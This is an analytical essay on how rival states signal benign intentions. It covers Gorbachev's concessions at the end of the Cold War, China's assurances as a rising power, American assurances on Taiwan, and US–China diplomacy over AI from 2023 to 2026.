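The governments that Stalin had installed in Eastern Europe began to fall in 1989, and Soviet soldiers stayed in their barracks. Poland got a non-communist prime minister in August, the Berlin Wall opened on 9 November, and communists had lost control of most of the region by the end of the year.

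In early December Bush and Gorbachev met at Malta. *The Christmas Gift That Keeps Giving* (American Diplomacy, 2024), a memoir by the American envoy who carried Bush's follow-up letter to Moscow, recalls that the two leaders declared the Cold War over. The Soviet Union would not intervene in Eastern Europe, and the United States would not "take advantage" of its restraint. Two weeks later fighting broke out in Romania, and Soviet forces again did not intervene.

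Giving up Eastern Europe was dangerous even for a peaceful Soviet Union, because the region had served as a buffer against invasion since 1945. A greedy Soviet Union would have lost more, since the region was also its base for any attack on the West. Moscow could not have regained its allies without a war. Losing them met the directive's test better than disbanding any number of divisions could have, and Bowen finds that, at Malta, Bush began to change his mind about Soviet intentions.

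Wohlforth, a realist political scientist, is less convinced by Gorbachev's restraint in 1989. The Soviet leadership had already balked at the cost of using force when the Solidarity trade union challenged Poland's government in 1980 and 1981. Brezhnev had sent an army into Afghanistan in 1979, so his restraint in Poland was hardly a sign of peaceful aims, and Gorbachev had less money than Brezhnev. But in 1981 Moscow pressed the Polish army to crush Solidarity, which it did, whereas in 1989 Gorbachev discouraged his allies from shooting.

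### Did economic decline force the concessions?

Wohlforth had developed this objection at length with Stephen Brooks in *Power, Globalization, and the End of the Cold War* (Brooks and Wohlforth, 2000). They argue that the Soviet Union retreated mainly because it could no longer afford the rivalry, and that the new ideas about security that other scholars credit for the retreat were largely a product of Soviet decline.

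By their figures, the American economy grew about one percentage point a year faster than the Soviet one in the decade before 1985. A gap of 0.8 points between Britain and Germany before the First World War had alarmed British leaders and led them to change strategy. Defence took 15 to 20 percent of Soviet output, at least four times the American share. Growth in Eastern Europe, which Moscow subsidised with cheap energy, fell from 3.2 percent a year in the 1970s to 0.9 percent in the early 1980s. In 1987 the Soviet Union made 51,000 personal computers and the United States more than 8.6 million. Soviet generals at the time expected microelectronics to transform warfare.

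Brooks and Wohlforth add that decline hurt the Soviet Union more than it had hurt earlier powers. The Soviet Union had one rival to measure itself against, the United States, and even on generous estimates its economy had never exceeded 57 percent the size of the American one. Every other rich country was on the American side. Gorbachev told the Politburo in October 1986 that the Soviet Union would lose another round of the arms race because "we are already at the limit of our capabilities".

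The Soviet retreat was weak evidence of Moscow's intentions if a greedy Soviet Union would have retreated too. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a security seeker has an 80 percent chance of making a certain concession and a prosperous greedy state has a 10 percent chance. Seeing the concession raises an observer's trust, meaning the probability that the state is a security seeker, from 0.2 to 0.67. If the greedy state is running out of money, its chance of making the concession might be 50 percent, and trust then rises only to 0.29.

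American officials reasoned much like this. An intelligence estimate of April 1989 reported that some analysts saw the new Soviet policies as largely tactical, driven by the need for "breathing space". The objection therefore helps to explain why Gorbachev needed to make so many concessions to earn even a little trust. Kydd's theory can accommodate this, but the objection is a bigger problem for the claim that the concessions proved his good intentions.

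Soviet decline explains some of Gorbachev's concessions better than others. A state that needed a pause in the rivalry would stop nuclear tests, leave a losing war and retire old tanks. It would have less reason to admit inspectors or let its alliance dissolve, because it would want to resume the contest later. Nor does poverty always produce concessions. North Korea kept its enormous army even after its economy collapsed in the 1990s. Brooks and Wohlforth mostly explain why Moscow changed its strategy, not what Western leaders learned from the change. They also note that nuclear weapons gave the Soviet Union a margin of safety. Even if Gorbachev was sincere, he therefore risked less than the size of his troop cuts suggests.

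Gorbachev also may not have known how much he was giving up. Suri (2024) observes that most policymakers did not fully understand where their decisions would lead. Gorbachev began his reforms to strengthen socialism, so the later collapse of Soviet power does not show what losses he had agreed to accept. By November 1989, though, he could see what was happening in Berlin and still did not send tanks.

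### What changed at home

Haas (2007), in *The United States and the End of the Cold War*, asked which Soviet changes American leaders had responded to. Haas compared when Reagan's and Bush's most important officials changed their assessments of the Soviet threat with when Soviet power, foreign policy and domestic politics shifted. The changes in assessment most closely matched the shifts in domestic politics. American leaders concluded that the Cold War was ending once they believed that Gorbachev held core liberal values and that liberal institutions would probably protect those values.

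Some participants remembered it in much the same way. The CIA's senior Soviet analyst thought the turning point came in 1988, after the Communist Party's conference that summer approved elections at lower levels of government and a more independent judiciary. Before then, the analyst said, sceptics could still argue that the country would drift back to "a Brezhnev-style system".

On 31 May 1988 Reagan said in Red Square that his phrase "evil empire" belonged to another time. He could have been responding to any of several recent events. Gorbachev had published his plans for political reform a few days earlier, the Senate had just approved the INF Treaty, and Soviet troops had begun leaving Afghanistan two weeks before.

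Bush is a better test because he took longer to persuade. Neither the party conference nor the troop cuts convinced him. Soviet voters voted out a number of party officials in the contested elections of March 1989, but two months later Bush was still saying that promises were not enough. His view changed around the time Eastern Europe became free. Given this timing, Soviet conduct abroad seems to have mattered to him at least as much as liberal institutions at home.

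### The leaders' friendship

Many accounts credit personal contact instead. Reagan and Gorbachev met at Geneva in 1985, Reykjavik in 1986, Washington in 1987 and Moscow in 1988. Reagan never softened towards communism, but he decided he could deal with Gorbachev. Margaret Thatcher and Gorbachev each said much the same about the other.

Unlike a troop cut, a meeting lets a leader explain what an ambiguous act means and hear which acts would matter to the other side. In the spring of 1987, George Shultz, Reagan's secretary of state and a trained economist, discussed Soviet economic reform with Gorbachev in Moscow. One historian judges that these conversations made Gorbachev's circle feel that a fiercely anticommunist administration was trying to help them.

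Personal meetings with Gorbachev persuaded the people who attended them more than those who did not. Bush regarded Reagan's gift for personal connection as partly a weakness, and Scowcroft worried that Gorbachev's charm had deceived Reagan. Bush's own lunch with Gorbachev on Governors Island had no detectable effect. Bowen compared the Soviet troop cuts of 1956, 1960 and 1988 and found little evidence for the personal-contact explanation, even in 1988. The Malta summit looks like an exception, but the Berlin Wall had opened three weeks earlier, so Bush had more to judge by than Gorbachev's manner.

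Walsh argues that policy is a poor guide to what a government believes, which is a problem for all these explanations. The United States agreed to reshape NATO to reassure Moscow but offered only a little economic help, although the Soviets arguably needed that more. A government with one set of beliefs should have been equally generous in both. Walsh argues that the two policies differed because the president and the Democratic majority in Congress could each block the other. They agreed on political cooperation, but Bush wanted to spend less than the Democrats did. A rival may therefore mistake a democracy's internal disagreement over spending for distrust.

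### Domestic policy as a signal

Kydd advises distrustful states to start with a small concession, but the students in the laboratory had trouble finding the right size when trust was low. A recent formal model explains how reforms at home could have served as another kind of opening move.

It assumes that a government's preferences at home correlate with its preferences abroad, so that a ruler who chooses to free dissidents is also more likely to want cooperation with the West. The correlation need not be perfect, and many domestic choices, such as a speed limit, carry no information about preferences abroad. It also assumes that the results of a domestic choice depend less on what the rival does than the results of a military choice do. A state that scraps its tanks is in danger if its rival keeps its own, but a state that legalises private restaurants gets the restaurants whatever its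 rival does.

The model calls this second property independence and measures it from 0 to 1. At 0, the payoff from an act depends on the rival's response as much as it does in an ordinary arms-control game. At 1, the rival's response makes no difference. In the model's main numerical example, a security seeker gets 1 from mutual cooperation, loses 0.9 if the rival cheats it, and loses 0.1 by cheating a cooperative rival. Mutual defection is worth 0. Now suppose that a security seeker is certain its rival will try to exploit whatever it does:

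| Independence of the act | Payoff from cooperating | Payoff from defecting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.90 | 0 |
| 0.3 | −0.33 | −0.03 |
| 0.45 | −0.045 | −0.045 |
| 0.7 | 0.43 | −0.07 |
| 1 | 1 | −0.10 |

Above 0.45, the security seeker does better by cooperating even when it expects the worst. If both states can take acts above that level, security seekers can reveal themselves however little the two sides trust each other. A greedy state does not copy them because it dislikes the reform and, since it thinks the other side is probably greedy too, expects to gain little from deceiving it. In the same model, two states limited to acts with no independence never start cooperating when trust is very low.

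A frightened state can also risk an act of any size if the act is sufficiently independent of its military security, whereas a military concession can be too large to risk. Its ruler can therefore begin with something dramatic and leave the cautious arms agreements for later.

Soviet policy from 1986 to 1988 fits this sequence fairly well. In December 1986 Gorbachev let the physicist Andrei Sakharov, the country's best-known dissident, return to Moscow from internal exile. Shultz wrote that the release impressed some of Gorbachev's harshest critics. Only about 1,000 Soviet Jews were given permission to emigrate that year. By 1988 the authorities were issuing some 80,000 exit visas a year, and the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, had invited Shultz to send him lists of names. Under *glasnost*, the policy of openness, cinemas showed a film attacking Stalinism and newspapers began to criticise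 the government. *Perestroika*, or restructuring, brought laws permitting private businesses and cooperatives. Thatcher treated the reforms as a promising sign for arms control, and Senator Sam Nunn, chairman of the Armed Services Committee, said that they had "undeniably improved" the climate between the superpowers.

Domestic reform was perhaps not necessary before the two sides could discuss large military concessions. In October 1986, two months before Sakharov's release, Reagan and Gorbachev nearly agreed at Reykjavik to abolish all their nuclear weapons. The talks failed over missile defence, but great distrust had not stopped the two leaders from discussing abolition.

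A government's treatment of its own people is also less closely correlated with its conduct abroad than the case suggests. In 1979 the Soviet Union let about 51,000 Jews emigrate, more than in any previous year, and in December it invaded Afghanistan. Khrushchev emptied most of Stalin's labour camps and then threatened the West over Berlin. A greedy government might also release prisoners to get American trade, and the release would depend on the American response after all.

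Some governments cannot reform without worrying about their rivals. Gorbachev seems to have had little fear that Western governments would exploit a freer press. Chinese leaders expect the West to work through journalists and students, so they would consider the same reform much less independent of their rivalry with the West, and might find it as dangerous as scrapping missiles.

### How illiberal acts reassured Washington

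In the model, acts other than liberal reforms can also build trust, but they have to reveal preferences that the observer finds compatible with its own. With some governments, for example, Washington wanted to know whether they opposed communism.

In May 1961 army officers led by Park Chung-hee overthrew South Korea's elected government. Park had past communist ties, and American intelligence analysts could not rule out that he was "a long-term Communist agent". The United States waited and withheld its support. Park's government suppressed communists, stepped up its anticommunist propaganda and pushed through economic reforms by decree. By October the American ambassador, Samuel Berger, was reporting that the regime "offers much hope", despite its authoritarian style. President Kennedy received Park at the White House in November. South Korea later sent soldiers to fight in Vietnam.

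The model describes this as trust-building in which only one side cooperates at first. Park acted while Washington waited, and he could tolerate the delay because he wanted a crackdown and a stronger economy anyway. He was also fairly confident that the Americans would support him once they trusted him. A leader with neither advantage would have stopped when Washington didn't respond to the first gesture.

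The crackdown was informative about Park's loyalties, because a real communist agent would have found it painful to lock up comrades. But the model defines a security seeker in this case as a government that shared Washington's anticommunism, and such a government might still attack its neighbours. South Korea also depended heavily on American aid, so Park's choices were less independent of the American response than they are in the model. The case is better evidence about how a patron judges a client than about how two rivals learn to trust each other.

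### Western assurances about NATO

Western governments also had to convince Moscow of their intentions. Thatcher urged Reagan in 1987 to encourage Gorbachev's reforms, and both leaders praised the reforms in public. This involved little risk, but it showed Gorbachev that his most hostile critics in the West did not want him to fail. Bush made a more substantial gesture in September 1991, a month after the failed coup. According to the History News Network's *Unilateral U.S. nuclear pullback in 1991 matched by rapid Soviet cuts* (2016), he telephoned Gorbachev to say that the United States was about to withdraw nuclear weapons without waiting for a treaty. Gorbachev announced matching withdrawals eight days later.

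Moscow received mainly verbal assurances about the future of NATO. In February 1990 the Soviet Union still had more than 300,000 soldiers in East Germany and a legal say in whether Germany could unite. US Secretary of State James Baker suggested to Gorbachev that if a united Germany stayed in NATO, the alliance's jurisdiction would not move "one inch" to the east. West German officials offered similar assurances. Within weeks the White House had dropped Baker's wording. The treaty on German unification, signed that September, barred foreign troops and nuclear weapons from the former East Germany but did not mention countries farther east. Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic joined NATO in 1999.

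Scholars disagree about whether NATO's eastward enlargement broke a promise. Mark Kramer argued in *The Myth of a No-NATO-Enlargement Pledge to Russia* (2009) that the 1990 talks concerned only East Germany, since the Warsaw Pact still existed and nobody was discussing Polish membership. Joshua Shifrinson replied in *Deal or No Deal?* (2016) that American officials repeatedly led Soviet leaders to believe NATO would stay where it was, and that informal understandings count in diplomacy. Gorbachev said in 2014 that enlargement beyond Germany had not come up in the talks, but that it later violated the spirit of what the West had told him.

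Under Kydd's theory, Gorbachev should have discounted these assurances even if Baker was sincere, because a United States that intended to expand NATO would have said the same things to get Soviet troops out of Germany. Baker gave up nothing by offering them, and American voters were unlikely to punish a president for admitting Poland. The assurances also could not bind Bill Clinton, who took office in 1993 and had made Gorbachev no promises. Gorbachev does not seem to have asked for a clause against expansion in the 1990 treaty, which would have made it harder for later presidents to enlarge NATO. Washington might have refused such a clause, and the peoples of Eastern Europe would have had good reason to object to it.

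## China's assurances as a rising power, and American assurances to China

Western governments doubted Gorbachev partly because the Soviet Union was running out of money for the rivalry. China has given its assurances while growing richer and stronger, so other governments want to know what it will do when it has fewer reasons to hold back.

### How growth changes the value of restraint

A greedy state that expects to be much stronger in ten years has good reason to behave well now. If it reveals its aims early, it has to pursue them while it is weak, and its rivals will probably try to slow its growth while they still can.

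Suppose, with invented numbers, that such a state values a territory at 100 and would lose 20 by fighting a war for it. The state values a gain ten years away half as much as the same gain today. Its chance of winning now is 40 percent, so attacking now is worth 40 minus 20, or 20.

| What happens over the ten years | Chance of winning afterwards | Value today of waiting | Greedy state's best choice |
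|---|---|---|---|
| Its rival lets it grow | 80% | 30 | Wait |
| Its power stays the same | 40% | 10 | Attack now |
| Its rival slows its growth, however it behaves | 50% | 15 | Attack now |

If its rival lets it grow, the greedy state keeps the peace for ten years, just as a security seeker would. Suppose that 95 percent of security seekers would keep the peace that long, along with 90 percent of greedy states when waiting benefits them and 20 percent when it doesn't. Ten peaceful years then raise an observer's estimate of the probability that a state is a security seeker from 0.5 to only 0.51 if waiting benefits greedy states, but to 0.83 if it doesn't.

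Yoder uses this logic to explain why Americans found it hard to judge China's intentions in the early 2000s. China had shown little sign of wanting to overturn the international order, but a hostile China would also have cooperated, because cooperation kept its economy growing and gave Washington no reason to contain it.

Whether the greedy state waits also depends on its patience. If it valued a gain in ten years at only a quarter of the same gain today, it would attack at once even while growing. Kyle Haynes similarly argued in *A Question of Costliness* (2019) that patient states can more easily fake good intentions. Americans who believe that Chinese leaders plan decades ahead therefore have an extra reason to discount Chinese restraint.

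The table's last row resembles limited containment by a declining state, a remedy that Yoder (2019) modeled formally in *Hedging for Better Bets*. Schram and Yoder similarly argue in *Putting Yourself Out There* that limited conflict can prevent a larger one and make assurances believable. But in the example the greedy state reveals itself by attacking, so the declining state must prefer a fight now to a worse one later. Containment also harms a security seeker, which may conclude that its rival is the greedy one. Yoder mentions another test, in which the declining state withdraws from a region and watches what the rising state does there, but using this test to learn about China's plans for Taiwan would be dangerous.

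A peaceful rising state can also look greedy. It may contribute little to the international order because a richer state already supports it. In the late nineteenth century, for example, Britain had to judge whether the protectionist United States shared its preference for open trade. Rising states also tend to settle disputes near home first. The United States quarrelled with Britain over the Western Hemisphere, won most of what it wanted, and then got on with Britain fairly well. Yoder thinks China's disputes with Washington in East Asia could end the same way, if the two countries' wider aims are compatible.

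### No first use

On 16 October 1964, the day of its first nuclear test, China promised never to be the first to use nuclear weapons, at any time or under any circumstances. The promise alone was weak evidence of China's intentions, because a state that planned to use nuclear weapons first could have made it too. The Soviet Union made a similar promise in 1982, but East German military papers that came to light after 1990 showed that the Warsaw Pact had kept planning for early nuclear use.

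China's nuclear forces were better evidence than its words that it did not plan to strike first. For decades it had only about 20 missiles that could reach most of the United States. They needed fuelling before launch, and China stored the warheads separately. A state planning to strike first would hardly have kept its weapons this way, because it left them exposed to an enemy's first strike.

But China also lacked the money and technology for a larger nuclear force, and would have lacked them even if its aims had been greedy. A first strike on either superpower would have been suicidal, so China's leaders gave up very little by promising not to launch one. Nobody could tell from that promise how they would behave if first use became more attractive.

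Critics of the pledge point to how quickly China's arsenal has grown. The Pentagon estimated that China had just over 200 warheads in 2020 and more than 600 by 2024, and it expects more than 1,000 by 2030. In 2021 researchers studying satellite photographs found about 300 new missile silos across three fields. The Pentagon also believes that China is preparing to launch on warning, which means firing after it detects incoming missiles but before they land. That would not strictly break the pledge, but a false alarm like the one Petrov faced in 1983 could lead China to fire first by mistake.

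Chinese officials answer that a state which promises not to use nuclear weapons first needs weapons that can survive a first strike. American missile defences and precise conventional weapons have made a small arsenal less safe, and the United States still has about 3,700 warheads in its stockpile. It has also refused to promise no first use. China proposed a no-first-use treaty to the other nuclear powers in 1994 and again in 2024. The Biden administration's 2022 nuclear review rejected such a policy as too risky, largely because American allies rely on the threat of first use.

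China could want 1,000 warheads out of fear, to be sure of retaliating if attacked, or out of greed, perhaps to keep the United States out of a war over Taiwan. Storing the warheads apart from the new silos would help to show which motive it had, because a state that wanted only to retaliate could more easily accept the delay in loading them. But outsiders can't easily check where the warheads are, and China does not publish how many it has.

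### "Peaceful rise"

In 2003 Zheng Bijian, a senior Communist Party adviser, began promoting the idea of China's "peaceful rise". He told American readers in 2005 that China did not seek hegemony. By then Chinese leaders had mostly switched to "peaceful development", because some officials worried that "rise" would alarm foreigners, and others worried that "peaceful" would weaken China's threats against Taiwanese independence. The phrase was slightly more than empty talk, because a promise of peace addressed to everyone could weaken a threat that Beijing wanted to keep.

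In 2005 Robert Zoellick, the US deputy secretary of state, responded to China's assurances by calling on it to become a "responsible stakeholder" and saying the world would look to "the evidence of actions". Powers and Strange (2023), in *Can Rising Powers Reassure?*, quote Xi Jinping as saying, after he met President Biden, that China had "no intention to challenge or displace the United States".

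American sceptics read these phrases alongside Deng Xiaoping's advice to hide one's capabilities and bide one's time, which sounds like the waiting strategy in the table. Many Chinese scholars interpret that advice as a call to be modest and concentrate on the economy. Yoder describes a later shift to "striving for achievement", in which Beijing openly stressed its willingness to fight over Taiwan and the South China Sea. This shift could come from a greedy state that had finished waiting, or from one that had always cared about those places and was now strong enough to say so. Xi had told the Politburo in January 2013 that China would keep to peaceful development but never give up its legitimate rights, so its restraint did not extend to territory it considered its own.

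### Xi's statement on the Spratly Islands

China, Vietnam, the Philippines, Malaysia, Taiwan and Brunei claim some or all of the Spratly Islands in the South China Sea. By 2015 China had built artificial islands on seven reefs there. At a White House news conference with President Obama on 25 September that year, Xi said that the construction did not target or affect any country and that "China does not intend to pursue militarization" (American Presidency Project, *The President's News Conference With President Xi Jinping of China*, 2015).

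He did not define the word. Two days earlier CNAS (2015), a Washington think tank, had warned that defining it would be difficult, because a harbour or radar can serve both rescuers and a navy, and because Beijing had already acknowledged that the islands would have some defensive uses.

In December 2016 satellite images appeared to show anti-aircraft guns and short-range anti-missile weapons on all seven reefs. Many American analysts said Xi had broken a pledge. The Diplomat's *New Weapons on China's Artificial Islands Don't Violate 'Non-Militarization'* (2016) disagreed. It pointed out that Chinese officials had spoken of "necessary" military defences before and after Xi's visit, and that "does not intend" is weaker than "will not". The weapons could hit only aircraft that came very close.

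Wang and Peng (2016), in *South China Sea Militarization*, gave the Chinese case more fully. They argued that other claimants had armed the reefs they held long before China did, and that American warships and aircraft were the real militarization. They concluded that China was entitled to defend its people there, and to add weapons if the threat grew. Beijing still has some grounds to complain about its neighbours. Pollock and Symon (2026), in *Could Vietnam's new South China Sea bases open a 'Pandora's box'*, report that Vietnam's land reclamation in the Spratlys is fast overtaking China's.

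China's later deployments are harder to defend on the same grounds. In April 2018 its defence ministry claimed a "natural right as a sovereign nation" to station troops and equipment on the islands, according to The Maritime Executive's *China Acknowledges Militarization of its Spratly Island Bases* (2018). By 2020 the US State Department was accusing Xi of breaking his word, citing anti-ship cruise missiles and expanded radar, according to VOVWORLD's *US criticizes China for breaking promises in East Sea*. The Asia Maritime Transparency Initiative (AMTI) tracks the islands by satellite. Its head, Gregory Poling, told reporters in 2025 that the three largest bases had more than 72 fighter hangars, The Independent reported. According to AMTI, China added at least six antenna sites there from 2023 to 2024, probably for mobile jamming or surveillance equipment.

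The Chinese reading fits the guns of 2016 fairly well but fits the cruise missiles badly, because they can sink ships far out at sea and so affect other countries. But if China is free to add weapons whenever it judges that the threat has grown, no deployment would clearly break the assurance, and Washington had almost nothing in Xi's words to check.

The statement also required little sacrifice from Xi. Pacific Forum (2016) reported that some Chinese analysts criticised it privately. This suggests that it hurt Xi slightly in domestic politics, but Americans were unlikely to notice private criticism.

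In February 2016, after China had put anti-aircraft missiles in the Paracel Islands, north of the Spratlys, the White House asked Xi to extend his statement on the Spratlys to the whole South China Sea, according to Rappler's *US presses Xi on South China Sea non-militarization*. In 2026 China began to build up Antelope Reef, also in the Paracels, which AMTI calls its first significant island-building in the sea since 2017. AsiaOne's *China completes first stage of work at disputed South China Sea reef* (2026) reported in August that analysts expected the reef to become part of China's largest military base in the sea. By November it had a runway nearly three kilometres long, according to CNA's *Beijing bolsters South China Sea push with new island runway* (2026). The new base doesn't contradict Xi's statement, because he spoke only of the Spratlys.

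China's aims remain unclear. Yoder lists four possible motives for its push in the South China Sea: natural resources, regional military power, control of shipping and national identity. Americans would have much less to fear if China wanted fish, gas and the return of territory it regards as lost than if it wanted to control trade routes. But China would claim to care about the territory in either case, so the claim doesn't reveal its motive.

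### Experiments on words and conduct

Powers and Strange tested how Americans weigh what a rising power says against what it does. In 2021 they surveyed 813 people who worked at American foreign policy think tanks and advocacy groups, and 551 members of the public. Both groups read about an unnamed country that was not a democracy, had grown quickly for years and would probably be much more powerful in 25 years.

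The researchers varied the country's conduct and its words separately. The country either ran its foreign aid by accepted international standards, coordinating with other donors and publishing its spending, or ignored those standards and mainly helped local elites. Its leaders said they were either satisfied or dissatisfied with how the main international economic institutions worked.

Conduct made a large difference:

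| Share who agreed | Aid followed the standards | Aid broke the standards |
|---|---|---|
| Policy staff: the country threatens US security | 29.5% | 56.2% |
| Public: the country threatens US security | 26.1% | 43.0% |
| Policy staff: it will change international rules in ways that hurt the US | 43% | 70.7% |
| Public: it will change international rules in ways that hurt the US | 36.7% | 55.6% |

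When a country was already behaving well, expressing satisfaction lowered the share who saw it as a threat by 14.9 percentage points in both groups. Reassuring words made no significant difference to how threatening a country seemed if it broke the standards. Good conduct raised policy staff's support for giving the country more influence in international institutions by about 24 points, but words had no detectable effect on that support.

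The results support Zoellick's emphasis on actions, but more than four in ten policy staff still expected harmful changes from a country that had followed the rules. The experiment can't show how much of this suspicion came from the country's growth and how much from its autocratic government, because every version included both. Conduct on aid was also easier to judge than missiles on a reef, because the researchers told participants which conduct met the standard, whereas China and the United States disagree about what counts as militarization.

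For *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (2021), Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro asked 1,028 American adults in March 2018 to imagine that China demanded American recognition of its claim to the Diaoyu Islands, which Japan administers as the Senkakus. China threatened to harass American forces if Washington refused, and promised peaceful relations if it agreed. Some respondents read that China was militarily stronger than the United States in the region, and others that it was weaker. Some read that it had kept an earlier deal with Vietnam over the Paracels, and others that it had pressed Vietnam for more.

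Respondents rated on a five-point scale how likely China was to leave American forces alone if it got the islands. Greater Chinese power lowered their belief in this assurance by 0.18 points, and a record of restraint raised it by 0.34. Greater power also made China's threat more believable, by 0.40 points, but a record of restraint did not make it less believable. A rising power that has kept its earlier promises can therefore offset some of the distrust its strength causes, without looking weak. For many Americans, China's conduct in the Spratlys now counts against its next assurance.

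### American assurances on Taiwan and regime change

The finding about power also applies to the United States, which remains the stronger military power overall. Chinese leaders have doubted American promises since the founding of the People's Republic. In January 1950 President Truman said that the United States would not intervene in China's civil war to protect Taiwan. But in June, after North Korea invaded the South, he sent the Seventh Fleet into the Taiwan Strait. American troops crossed into North Korea that October, and Cebul and colleagues cite the political scientist Thomas Christensen's finding that this convinced Mao of American aggression and led him to dismiss later promises of restraint.

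American leaders have offered Beijing two main assurances. One is that the United States does not support Taiwan's independence, as President Clinton said publicly in Shanghai in 1998. The other is that it does not seek to change China's political system, as Secretary of State Antony Blinken said in May 2022. President Biden gave Xi Jinping both assurances when they met in November 2022, according to the Chinese account of the meeting.

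Americans can point to a long record in support of their country's assurances to China. The United States ended diplomatic relations with Taiwan in 1979, and no president has restored them. American officials say they sell Taiwan weapons because China keeps adding to the forces it could use against the island. These officials also see no conflict between criticising China's treatment of its citizens and accepting that the Communist Party governs the country.

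Chinese officials see the record differently. In 1982 Washington said it intended to gradually reduce its arms sales to Taiwan, but ten years later President George H. W. Bush approved the sale of 150 fighter aircraft. A memorandum by Ronald Reagan, which the American government declassified in 2019, shows that Reagan made the reduction depend on China staying committed to a peaceful solution. Americans think this explains the later sales, but in Beijing's view the promise came with a condition that China never accepted.

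Congress can undo an assurance even when the president means it. In April 1995 the secretary of state, Warren Christopher, indicated to China's foreign minister that Taiwan's president, Lee Teng-hui, would not get a visa for a private visit. Congress then urged President Clinton to admit Lee, voting 396 to 0 in the House and 97 to 1 in the Senate, and Clinton gave way. China tested missiles near Taiwan that summer. When Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the House, visited Taiwan in 2022, the White House explained that Congress was independent. Americans regard that as a constitutional fact. A Chinese official could accept it and still conclude that a president can commit only part of the American government, or could suspect that the president was using Congress as an excuse.

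Presidents also contradict themselves and each other. Biden said four times in 2021 and 2022 that the United States would defend Taiwan, and each time officials said that policy had not changed. In July 2020, less than two years before Blinken's assurance about China's political system, Secretary of State Mike Pompeo called on free nations to "induce" China to change and to empower its people. In February 2025 the State Department removed the sentence about not supporting Taiwan's independence from its website, calling this a routine update. A government could publish that sentence without meaning it, but Beijing may still have learned something from its removal, since a government that meant it had little reason to remove it.

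American support for civil society makes the assurance about China's political system hard for the Party to believe. At the 2015 news conference, Obama welcomed the rise of a peaceful and stable China, then criticised its restrictions on journalists, lawyers and civil society groups. The National Endowment for Democracy, which Congress funds, has for years given money to groups working on human rights in China. In 2025 the Trump administration cut funding for the endowment and for American broadcasters to China. These cuts would have been a real sacrifice for an American government bent on regime change. But the administration was cutting programmes around the world for its own reasons, and courts, Congress or a later president could reverse the cuts, so Beijing had little reason to read them as a signal.

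American denials of hostile intent also come alongside measures that hurt China. In May 2023 the G7, which includes the United States, said its policies were "not designed to harm China". Seven months earlier, Washington had restricted sales of advanced computer chips to Chinese companies. RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, describes the same pattern in military affairs. When the Pentagon said in January 2023 that changes to its forces in Japan were for deterrence, China's foreign ministry replied that they were meant to suppress China's development.

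The United States gave a costlier assurance in December 2003. Taiwan's president, Chen Shui-bian, was planning a referendum that Beijing saw as a step towards independence. George W. Bush, with the Chinese premier beside him at the White House, said he opposed any unilateral attempt to change the status quo and criticised Chen's conduct. This angered some of Bush's conservative supporters, and it came three months before an election that Chen narrowly won. An American government that secretly wanted an independent Taiwan would have been far less willing to risk angering its supporters and weakening Chen. But Bush also wanted Chinese help with North Korea, so Beijing could not be sure how long his opposition would last.

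Some American scholars want Washington to give more assurances of this kind. Bonnie Glaser, Jessica Chen Weiss and Thomas Christensen argued in *Taiwan and the True Sources of Deterrence* (2023) that a threat to defend Taiwan works only if Beijing believes it will not lose the island by holding back. If Chinese leaders expect Taiwan to move towards independence under American protection whatever they do, they have little to gain from restraint. But if China is greedy, stronger assurances could persuade it that American resolve is weakening, and Taiwan would suffer most from that mistake.

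## What Washington and Beijing have signalled about AI, 2023 to 2026

American and Chinese leaders have exchanged assurances about artificial intelligence since 2023, much as they have about Taiwan. Both governments say humans must stay in control of AI. Each suspects the other of wanting a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead so large that its holder could impose its preferred outcome on every rival and stay ahead.

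In this rivalry, a security seeker would prefer both countries to develop AI carefully, even if it could race ahead while the other held back. A greedy state would encourage its rival to be careful and use the time to pull ahead. Both types of state would call for safety and cooperation, so such calls reveal little about which type a state is.

### One round of talks and a sentence about nuclear weapons

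Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to hold government talks on AI when they met in California in November 2023. A month earlier, Washington had tightened its limits on selling advanced chips to China. Officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans complained about China's misuse of AI, the Chinese complained about American restrictions on their AI industry, and the two sides issued no joint statement. The two governments held no second round before Biden left office.

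According to the White House, Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima on 16 November 2024 that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States had already made that commitment for its own forces, and that May an American official had publicly invited China and Russia to do the same. Biden therefore gave up nothing new, and he got a statement from Xi that Washington had been asking for.

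A greedy leader could have made the statement just as easily, since few rulers, however aggressive, would want a computer to decide when to start a nuclear war. It is harder to decide how far officers should rely on AI to detect an attack when they have only minutes to judge, as Petrov did in 1983. A human could make the final decision and still be acting on a machine's mistake. Neither government could inspect the other's command software, so neither could check even the narrow promise.

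On 2 December, sixteen days after the Lima meeting, Washington restricted sales of the memory chips used in AI systems and added about 140 Chinese companies and institutes to a trade blacklist. The next day China banned exports to the United States of several metals used in electronics.

### The talks restart in Beijing

Donald Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. Four days after the visit, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said that Trump and Xi had agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

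Agreeing to talk required almost nothing of either leader, and China may have gained by it. *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, judged that Xi's wider diplomacy at the summit was meant to buy time and head off new American tariffs and export controls. If talks make Washington slower to restrict chips, a greedy China would want them at least as much as a security seeker would. Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai, more hopeful, thought the visit had helped move AI into a more pragmatic framework for dialogue.

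American conduct before the summit was less friendly. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) reports that the State Department had sanctioned three Chinese companies over satellite imagery that helped Iran strike American forces. A memo by Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal advanced AI from American companies. A White House that sincerely wanted cooperation might still have published the memo if it believed the accusation. Chinese officials had to decide whether the memo or the agreement to talk better reflected American plans.

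### A call to slow down

The accusations resumed on 8 September, when three American security agencies said that six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, had engaged in large-scale distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Reuters later reported that in talks in July, Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique.

Distillation is weak evidence of what the Chinese government wants from AI, because a company that cannot buy enough chips has a commercial reason to learn from a rival's model, whatever its government's aims. But it makes American restraint look riskier, because Americans who slowed down would not know whether Chinese companies were using the time to copy existing American models.

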